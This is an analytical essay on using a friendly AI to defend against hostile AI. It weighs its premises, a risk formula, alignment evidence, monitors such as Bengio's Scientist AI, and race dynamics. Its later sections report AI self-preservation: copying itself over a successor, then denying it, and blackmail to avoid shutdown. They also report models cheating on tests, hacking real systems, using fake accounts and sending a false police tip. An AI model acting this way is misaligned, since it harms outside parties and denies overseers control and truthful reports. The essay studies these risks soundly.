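# Friendly AI as a defence against hostile AI, and the comparison with how people restrain one another

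## The case for using a friendly AI against a hostile one

One proposed defence against a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is a trustworthy AI that its builders finish first or keep more powerful. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, recount that in the 2000s the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) planned to create the first such AI itself.

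Sam Altman gave a much-quoted version of this case in December 2015, when he, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, then a nonprofit that meant to make its work available to everyone. Steven Levy, interviewing Altman and Musk for Backchannel, asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Altman replied that good people are in the majority and their "collective force" keeps the bad ones in check. He thought many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reprints the exchange. According to The Verge's report of the interview, *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit* (2015), Altman worried more about a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

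Altman answers that AI can defend people against AI, and he compares this to how human society already restrains its bad members. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Malice and side effects

A friendly AI, also called an aligned AI, is one that reliably acts in ways that are good for people. *AIShield*, a Lifeboat Foundation page by Bach, Berleant and Potapov, defines the term less strictly, as a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any intellectual task a human can, whose effect on humanity would be positive. Reliability matters for a defender because an AI could do good on balance and still fail occasionally, which is hard to accept in a system with the power to disable other systems.

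A hostile AI is any AI whose actions threaten people on a large scale, whether through malice, misuse or indifference. Some hostile AIs are malicious: someone built or instructed them to do harm. Others are rogue: they pursue harmful goals outside anyone's control. An AI can be both if someone builds it to do harm and then loses control of it. A defending AI is a friendly AI that people use to detect, block or stop hostile ones.

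Altman's Dr. Evil is a case of malice. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, also had malice in mind when he wrote in a Facebook post of early 2016 that an AGI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable" to take over the world. Muehlhauser (2016), a former executive director of MIRI, answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent AI. The usual worry, he wrote, concerns instrumental goals, which an AI would pursue because they help with almost any task. These include staying switched on and acquiring money, computing power and materials. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, had earlier used the example of a superhuman machine whose only goal is to solve a problem in mathematics. It has no feelings about people, but it can still use the resources they live on, and it has a reason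 to get them out of the way because they would object.

Muehlhauser also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a system that controls *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, if a factory manager's AI has output as its only objective, the best plan is to spend nothing on cleaning the waste water, because that money could go to output instead. The AI can pollute the river without aiming to, because its objective doesn't include the river.

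Muehlhauser understated how much people feared malice. Bach and colleagues list AI deliberately designed for evil ends among the dangers, and at one point say that it ought to be the main focus of present work. On the same page, though, they rank unintended consequences as the most important danger, giving the example of an AI that eradicates malaria by eradicating all mammals. In 2026, AI caused small-scale harm without a malicious builder. Fortune (2026) noted that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* describes one of these, in which an OpenAI agent that should have been inside an isolated test environment attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents had used secret message boards to coordinate their escape, and they recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them.

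A defence against malicious people can start by finding those with bad intentions and keeping dangerous tools away from them. That approach can miss an AI whose hostility is a side effect of badly specified goals, because it may come from a respectable laboratory whose staff believe they have built a friendly one. Its early moves may also look like ordinary work, since many legitimate jobs involve acquiring money and access. A defending AI would therefore have to judge what other AIs are doing and where it leads, whoever owns them. It would also have to be free of the same fault. Its builders could mean well and still specify its goals wrongly, and if the AIs of one period share a training method, they may all share the mistake, including the defender.

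### Three versions of the proposal

Supporters of the idea have different kinds of defender in mind. One is a guardian, a friendly AI that is built first and then prevents or contains any hostile one. Bach and colleagues write on the *AIShield* page that "the best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI", and they support MIRI's work for that reason. But they also argue that the first AGI is unlikely to be friendly, because almost nobody is designing for friendliness. If they are right, the guardian would be built after another AGI and would have to catch up with it.

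Altman's version of the case relies on a majority of good AIs, spread among many people, rather than a single guardian. In the same interview, which Elektor Magazine quotes, Musk added that AI should become an extension of each person and not "a large central intelligence". AIs would then be about as good and as bad as their owners, which makes the comparison with human society a natural one.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a related argument in a July 2024 essay in favour of open-source AI. Meta was then publishing its models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and retrain them. As Time reported, Zuckerberg held that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". Altman's argument relies on the good outnumbering the bad, whereas Zuckerberg expects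 large actors to use their greater computing power to police small ones. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist whom Time interviewed, replied that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", an objection that does not apply to an argument based only on numbers of people.

Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), that a significant change in what AI can do might make it unsafe to open-source. He sets out his position most fully in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues that safety depends on a balance of power. People in a free society have tools that can do harm, he writes, but the police and the military have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, he expects defenders to have more computing power and sometimes better models. He rejects the idea of a single superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) as guardian, because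 people's values conflict and it could not be benevolent to all of them. He concedes that an AI that improves itself might get so much more out of each chip that it would become more powerful than everyone else combined, with only a fraction of the world's computing power. To prevent this, he wants several laboratories to reach that point at about the same time, while most computing power is used for people's own goals. Platformer's criticism is that he treats safety as a matter of who holds power, when the first problem is whether anyone can control the systems.

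OpenAI did not keep to the 2015 plan. In an early email that the programmer Simon Willison has reproduced, co-founder Ilya Sutskever considered a hard takeoff, a jump from modest to far superhuman ability within days or months. If safe AI were also harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever later told The Verge of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong". Boucher's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article* quotes him in arguing against leaving such AI to a for-profit company. Altman has kept the political half of the idea. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called the democratisation of AI "the only fair and safe path forward", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam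 Altman* reports that he also called for society-wide defences, for example against people who misuse open biology models to create pathogens.

LeCun suggested a specialist version of this defence in the same Facebook post. He wrote that if somebody built a malevolent AGI, others could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it, and that with equal computing power the specialist would win. He tagged the whole post as not really serious, so Muehlhauser did not take up the suggestion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses a similar idea seriously, under the name "existential safety system". This is a unit of people, automated tools or both that exists mainly to protect the public from risks to human survival. It could, for example, issue shutdown commands to powerful automated systems so that people could switch them off quickly and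 investigate.

These versions overlap, since a majority of AIs that works too well can turn into a guardian. Turchin and colleagues describe a net of many AIs that together act as police, much as an immune system stops a cancerous cell from growing without limit. If such AIs coordinate well, the result may be what the researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan". AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* points out that a Leviathan with uncontested power would in effect be a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level that no rival can challenge.

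### The premises

Whichever defender its supporters prefer, the argument needs the same six premises.

1. Someone will build a hostile AI, because prevention cannot be relied on.
2. Only AI can counter it.
3. A trustworthy defender can be built.
4. It will be ready in time.
5. It will be strong enough to win.
6. It will be allowed to act and will not be abused.

The case for premise 1 is that a ban or a method of confinement has to work everywhere. Muehlhauser and Bostrom consider the plan of confining a dangerous AI, for instance by cutting it off from the internet. Even if one team succeeds, other teams are probably close behind, and some of them will be less careful. Turchin and colleagues think a worldwide ban would be unworkable without something like a world government to enforce it, and would be likely to help mainly those who ignore it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions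 On Open Weights*, defenders of open models used the same reasoning in the 2026 dispute over open weights, saying that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". But prevention that sometimes fails is still useful. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), expects organisations that break the rules to work in secret, probably with less money and fewer of the best scientists. Their AIs would then be weaker, which would leave less for a defending AI to do.

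In support of premise 2, Bengio observes that society's protections against crime developed as defences against humans, and that nobody knows how well they would work against a stronger intelligence. He adds that computer defences are mostly designed for one carefully written piece of hostile code, whereas an AI could launch a great variety at once. This is a good reason to include AI among the defences, but it does not justify the word "only" in the premise. Bengio himself suggests making it harder for unregistered buyers to order synthetic biology products, and Zuckerberg wants tighter control of harmful physical materials. Both measures apply where an AI, however clever, needs something from the physical world. The proposal still works if premise 2 is weakened to the claim that the other defences will not be enough by themselves.

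Premises 1 and 2 give reasons for wanting a defending AI. The other four concern whether one would work, and they have drawn most of the objections. On trustworthiness, AISafety.info says that nobody currently knows how to align such an AI reliably. Building a less powerful AI may not make the problem much easier. The researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", only somewhat more intelligent than people, which would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep things under control while humanity worked out how to build something better. Turchin and colleagues cite the objection that making the Nanny safe would require solving nearly all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe.

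Whether a friendly AI is ready in time depends on the head start, the time between the first AI of a given ability and the next one that someone else builds, and on the alignment tax, the extra time, cost or lost ability that comes with making an AI safe. If the tax is larger than the head start, a less careful builder gets there first. Scott Alexander's reply to OpenAI in Slate Star Codex centres on this danger. Whether the friendly AI is strong enough depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. AISafety.info gives the example of disease, where infecting people may be intrinsically much easier than curing them. In that case, a defender with twice the attacker's resources could still lose.

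Premise 6 is about politics. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that, by definition, preventing the death of everyone requires that the power to prevent it exist somewhere, whether in one place or in many. Whoever holds that power can misuse it, a risk that *ARCHES* also acknowledges for its safety systems. Permission to use the power is also a problem. Turchin and colleagues note that a guardian in the United States that stopped a rival AI in China might be committing an act of war, and that a state might strike first if it saw such a guardian coming.

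The argument works only if all four conditions hold together, which is more demanding than any one of them alone. If each had a 0.8 chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

The comparison with human society is separate from these premises, but it gives some evidence for premises 5 and 6, since people do mostly contain their worst members and keep the police from taking over. It cannot support premise 3, because Altman's majority of good people already exists, whereas somebody would have to build the majority of good AIs. Bengio also points out that the comparison depends on rough equality, where no member of a society is strong enough to defy all the others safely. Most humans have comparable levels of intellect, so many weaker people can combine against a stronger one, and where some have had hugely more power than others,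 things have often gone badly for the weak. The majority version of the argument depends on the comparison, but a supporter of the guardian version can drop it without loss, because a guardian is meant to be stronger than everyone else.

### Putting numbers on the defence

Bengio's 2023 FAQ also has a simple formula that shows what a defender would have to achieve. He asks readers to assign probabilities to four statements, assuming that society makes no relevant change to its regulations.

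- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defensive measures will protect us from catastrophe.

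B corresponds to malicious AI and C to rogue AI. Writing PA for the probability of A, and so on, the risk of catastrophe is roughly

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If the two are treated as independent, this is 1 minus the product of the chances that each does not happen. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail. Bengio's D covers only existing defences, so using the formula to judge a future defending AI requires extending D to include it. PD is then the chance that defences of every kind hold.

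If all four probabilities are 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the middle factor is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.1875. A defending AI that raises PD to 0.9 without changing the other probabilities reduces the risk to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.0375, a fifth of what it was.

But the other probabilities may change too. What builders learn from making a powerful defender can make superhuman AI cheaper for others to build, which raises PA. PC may also rise. A defender must act quickly, without waiting for orders, and must survive attack, so its builders have reason to give it the autonomy and drive for self-preservation that appear in statement C as signs of danger. Suppose that PA and PC both rise to 0.8 while PB stays at 0.5. The middle factor becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the risk is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072. This is nearly double the 0.0375 of the hopeful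 calculation, though still well below the original 0.1875. With these side effects, the defender makes the world safer only if it raises PD above about 0.74.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so Bengio recommends averaging the product over a range of values, for instance from a poll of experts. He also says that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of a thousand would cut the overall risk by almost as much, which is right if each person with access is very unlikely to misuse it. If a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the catastrophic instruction, PB is about 0.63; if only a thousand have access, it is about 0.001. But if each person's chance were one in a thousand, the same restriction would only reduce PB from near certainty to 0.63. The majority version widens access instead, which raises PB towards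 1, so the outcome depends on how much the extra defenders can raise PD.

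## Whether the defending AI can be trusted

The main objection to premise 3 (that people can build a trustworthy defender) is that the plan is circular. To stop a hostile AI cleverer than any human, a defending AI would probably have to enter computers that its operators do not own, act faster than people can check, and keep working while the hostile AI tries to disable it. These abilities would be dangerous in a system with the wrong goals. The defender's builders must therefore know how to align a superhuman AI, and people fear hostile AI largely because nobody knows how to do that.

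The objection is strongest when a laboratory worries that its own AI will go rogue by accident. If the laboratory can align a defender of equal ability, it could have used the same method on the first AI, and if it can't, the defender is a second danger. The objection has less force when the threat comes from malicious or careless builders, who might ignore a method of alignment even if someone published it. Bengio notes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that knowing how to build a safe superintelligent AI would not by itself stop other people from building an unsafe one. A defender would therefore still be useful after researchers had solved alignment, but it is not a substitute for solving it.

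Bengio also thinks that a nearly aligned AI could be dangerous, because the difference in power between the AI and people may amplify a slight misalignment. He compares this to corporations, which society asks to make a profit within the law. The more powerful a company is, the more likely it is to find loopholes that are profitable but harmful, and it may even lobby for laws that suit it. A defending AI would have fairly similar orders to the AI in Bengio's military example, which is told to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure, works out that it needs more experience and data first, and comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles.

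AIs in experiments have already tried to stay switched on, one of the instrumental goals that Muehlhauser described. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio described one such experiment by the research group Apollo. While working on another task, an AI came across files showing that a new version would replace it. It planned to copy itself over the new version and ran the command to do so. When a human asked what had happened, it claimed not to know. Nobody had told it to protect itself. This was a controlled experiment, and the researchers could follow the plan in the AI's written reasoning. But the tendency would be especially awkward in a defending AI, which would have to let its owners shut it down while resisting an enemy who tried to do the same, even one impersonating the owners.

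### A narrower job

Supporters of a defending AI can reply that it only has to be good enough for one task, such as finding hostile AIs and cutting them off. Its builders could switch it on only in emergencies and leave everything else to people. A fault in its understanding of human values might then never matter. LeCun's narrow AI, whose only purpose was to destroy a malevolent one, is a defender of this kind.

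AI already does some bounded safety work of this kind well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned AI agents to reduce ten known faults in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and kept adjusting the method to raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

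Chen and colleagues considered this job comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. The reply is therefore persuasive for defensive work that people can check before relying on it, such as a proposed repair to a faulty program. It is less persuasive for a defender that has a few minutes to disable another AI on a live network, because nobody can test that action beforehand.

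A defender with a short list of duties would still face situations in which it could successfully turn on people. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls these situations "dangerous inputs". On Carlsmith's account, developers first make an AI follow instructions on safe inputs, but its motives must also keep it from going rogue on dangerous ones. An AI strong enough to defeat a superhuman enemy would face dangerous inputs whenever it did its job. Its developers could not safely test it on them, because a failed test would be a real disaster. They would have to predict its behaviour from tests in which it could not successfully go rogue.

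### How far good behaviour carries over

A prediction of that kind assumes that what an AI learns in training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had already found that some models from across the industry blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The team measured this kind of misbehaviour with three honeypots, which are scenarios that offer an AI an unethical way to reach its goal. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

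Training the model on about 10,000 examples of similar scenarios in which the assistant refused the bait reduced the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A very different set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set.

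The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents also lasted through the later training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

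These results support premise 3. Training on advice and stories changed the model's behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples, and teaching it reasons worked better than showing it correct choices. But the study also shows how a developer could mistakenly trust a defender. Training directly on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test without improving the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A defender would almost inevitably face such situations, because nobody has examples of a superhuman attack to train it on.

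Another problem was that Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to make this recognition less likely. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 behaved significantly worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Their explanation is that the model then stops acting as the character it learned in safety training and draws instead on what it has read about AIs, much of it science fiction. An enemy might look for ways to cause the same lapse in a defending AI.

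Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Even so, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues identified some kinds of training that carry over but warned that they had no systematic evidence of how the methods would work on larger models. Lindsey added that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who read a model's reasoning to find out why it behaved well can therefore learn less than before.

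### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Developers can also see how often a model breaks the rules when little is at stake. One public measure is the cheating rate in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. As Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

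| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The best models do well here, and the spread among Google's three suggests that a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Whether 0.8% is low enough depends on how often a defender has to act. If each task carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). At 4.1% per task, the chance would be more than 98%.

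The chances are probably not independent, though. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could also come from an agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. Such an agent would be a safer defender than the average implies if it never met that scenario, but an enemy who discovered the scenario could create it on purpose.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That seems reasonable. It is much harder to argue that an agent that works honestly on small tasks will be reliable in a crisis, because those tasks give it far less power than it would have in the crisis.

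Cheating is also more common in work closer to a defender's. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the rate of cheating was 33.0%. Some models, for example, searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, but the rate was still 8.5%, and eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four, a warning increased the cheating, and across the models it shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. A defending AI would need to respect limits on where it may go and what it may touch, and these results suggest that stating the limits clearly is not enough.

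### Unauthorised actions on real systems

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

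Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. Here the models had some excuse, because their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the cases, which dated from January 2026 and was discovered only in August. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is some evidence that such break-ins are rare, but it does not give a failure rate, because in many of those transcripts the model may have had no chance to reach a real system.

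A report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, which Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists under 9 October 2026, described more cases. Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

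These incidents weaken the reply that a defender need only be good enough for a bounded task. Fetching a piece of data from a network is a tightly bounded task, and the harm came from the means the model used. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the earlier incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A defender whose only task is to stop a hostile AI could have both faults.

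The cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards that normally prevent a released model from hacking, but a defending AI that had to break into an enemy's computers would also need to run without them. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's scenario. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models detected that they were being tested. If they did detect it, the improvement is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real conflict.

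### Low risk from limited ability

Anthropic publishes its overall judgement in a regular risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that in the August 2026 edition the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In the *Risk Report* (2026) itself, Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger. It also acknowledges that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as opposed to pervasive misalignment, may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

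METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though METR says that nothing was removed and that it did not change any of its conclusions.

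For premise 3, METR's reason matters more than its verdict. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, that reassurance disappears once the model is strong enough to defeat a superhuman enemy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The evidence of 2026 supports trusting the best models with defensive work that people can check and undo, but not yet letting one act alone against an AI more capable than any that exists.

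### Scientist AI

Some designs try to avoid the problem by giving the trusted part of the system no goals. The best known is Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would only explain and predict, rather than choose actions to bring about a goal as an agent does. It would form hypotheses about how the world works, give each one a probability, and use them to answer questions. Bengio argues that every scenario in which people lose control of an AI involves an agent, so a system without agency should be safe from that kind of failure.

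The training would also differ from the usual kind. Bengio compares present methods to the training of an actor, who learns first to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say what they say. Suppose a job candidate in the training text says, "I agree with you." An ordinary language model learns that people say such things in interviews. A Scientist AI would take as true only that the candidate said it, and would look for the most likely explanation, which might be agreement or a wish to get the job. Bengio hopes this would produce honest answers, whereas a model that predicts what a person would say can pick up people's lies and self-deception along with their knowledge.

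The Scientist AI's most important early use for safety would be as a guardrail. An ordinary agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will harm people, and the system rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Predicting harm requires a good understanding of the world but not a goal. Bengio thinks that today's monitors are too weak and that powerful agents will eventually overcome them. Using the most advanced agents as monitors would carry a different risk, because they might be deceptive. He compares the monitor to a prison guard, who holds the keys and so must not deceive, even if the prisoners do.

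A system that only predicts cannot stop an attack by itself. It could identify a program as malicious, forecast where it will spread or pick out the repair most likely to work, but a person or another system would have to act on the answer. As a guardrail, it can block only the agents whose operators have installed it, and a malicious builder would leave it out. It does cover an AI that starts to go wrong inside a careful laboratory, the case where the circularity objection is strongest.

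Against that builder's AI, the defence would need an agent to carry out countermeasures, with a Scientist AI checking each one first. Bengio suggests non-agentic systems as building blocks for safe agents. This arrangement is less circular than relying on an aligned agent, since the agent could have bad goals as long as the Scientist AI reliably caught its harmful proposals. But the Scientist AI would have to be very accurate, which would be difficult. Many countermeasures do some harm, such as disconnecting a server that a hospital also uses, so it would have to weigh that harm against the harm of letting the attack continue. It would also have to make that comparison when the enemy may be cleverer than anything in its data.

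False alarms could also slow the defence down. Suppose one in every million actions the agent proposes would be catastrophic, and the Scientist AI catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. A million proposals would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and, usually, one correct alarm. If people had to review each alarm, the defender would lose much of its speed. If the system automatically rejected every flagged action, an enemy could try to steer the defender into situations where the actions it needed would be flagged.

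A powerful predictor also might not stay free of agency. Bengio admits that it is not obvious that anyone can build one, and says that the design must leave no hidden agent inside. Even if the design succeeds, people could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Something similar happened to language models, which, as Bengio observed in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, had little agency until programs such as Auto-GPT made them pursue goals.

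A Scientist AI might be more useful for building a defender than for fighting alongside one. Bengio calls it "crazy dangerous" to let the most advanced agents do AI research, because a deceptive agent could hide a backdoor in its successor. He wants non-agentic systems to do that research instead. Chen and colleagues did use agents, but on tasks whose results they could check with benchmarks. Unless a rival is about to finish first, people have time to examine each answer during research on a defender, which they would not have in a battle.

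## Whether the friendly AI can be built first

A trustworthy defender is useless if a hostile AI wins before the defender is ready. Premise 4 assumes that the defender will be ready in time, and Scott Alexander attacked that assumption on Slate Star Codex in 2015. He thought OpenAI's founders were worrying about the wrong villain, a Dr. Evil who controls the first superintelligence. If Dr. Evil could control it at all, Alexander wrote, that would already be more than anyone had a right to expect. He proposed a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test and adjust his AI until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first.

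The first superintelligence will protect human values if Dr. Good wins, but if Dr. Amoral wins, it will have no concern for people and will probably cut their future short. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because he skips the years of testing. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would realise what was at stake and join Dr. Good.

Alexander thought OpenAI's plan to publish its work would destroy the hope of building a friendly AI first. In his example, Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and decides not to build a superintelligence until the safety work is done, but puts its results on the internet. Dr. Amoral downloads them, runs them on his supercomputer and builds a superintelligence first. Alexander argued that when all research is open, the most careless person in the world determines how soon a superintelligence is built. He compared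 the plan to an imaginary group in 1920 who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford and send the instructions to every household, even though a small mistake in building it would destroy half the world.

Alexander partly revised this objection in a 2026 footnote in Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could compete with the leading laboratories. Training a leading model turned out to need a great deal of computing power. Dr. Amoral can therefore run a published model and retrain it to hack, but he can't easily build its successor.

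Dr. Good's years of testing are an alignment tax, and its size matters as much as the length of his lead. Part of the tax is the work of discovering a method that succeeds. Once somebody publishes the method, every other developer can use it with much less effort, so publishing safety research lowers the tax even for Dr. Amoral. But publishing research that makes AI more capable helps him win. The two kinds of research are sometimes hard to separate, because an AI that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product.

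The rest of the tax recurs with each new model, as developers test it, monitor it and hold back some of its abilities. The training may take few resources, as it did for Kutasov and colleagues, but nobody knows how long it would take to test a defensive AI stronger than any that exists today.

### Takeoff speed and the value of a head start

The value of a head start depends on how quickly AI improves. If the ability of the best AI doubles every year, for example, a builder with a six-month lead has an AI about 1.4 times as able as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the AI 64 times as able.

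Alexander thought that OpenAI's plan to give everyone an AI made most sense if AI improves slowly. Many developers would then have AIs of roughly equal ability and time to adjust them until they cooperated well, and the main worry would be who controlled them. In a hard takeoff, an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January might be building a ring around the sun on 1 February. The plan would then have little point, because almost no time would pass between the first useful AI and AIs that nobody controlled.

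A friendly AI can serve as a guardian only if AI progress happens at an intermediate speed. If progress is very fast, even a short lead is decisive, but the builder has to finish testing before others catch up, and tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow are a poor guide to how a superhuman one will behave. If progress is slow, the builder has plenty of time to test, but a six-month lead doesn't give anyone the power to stop everyone else.

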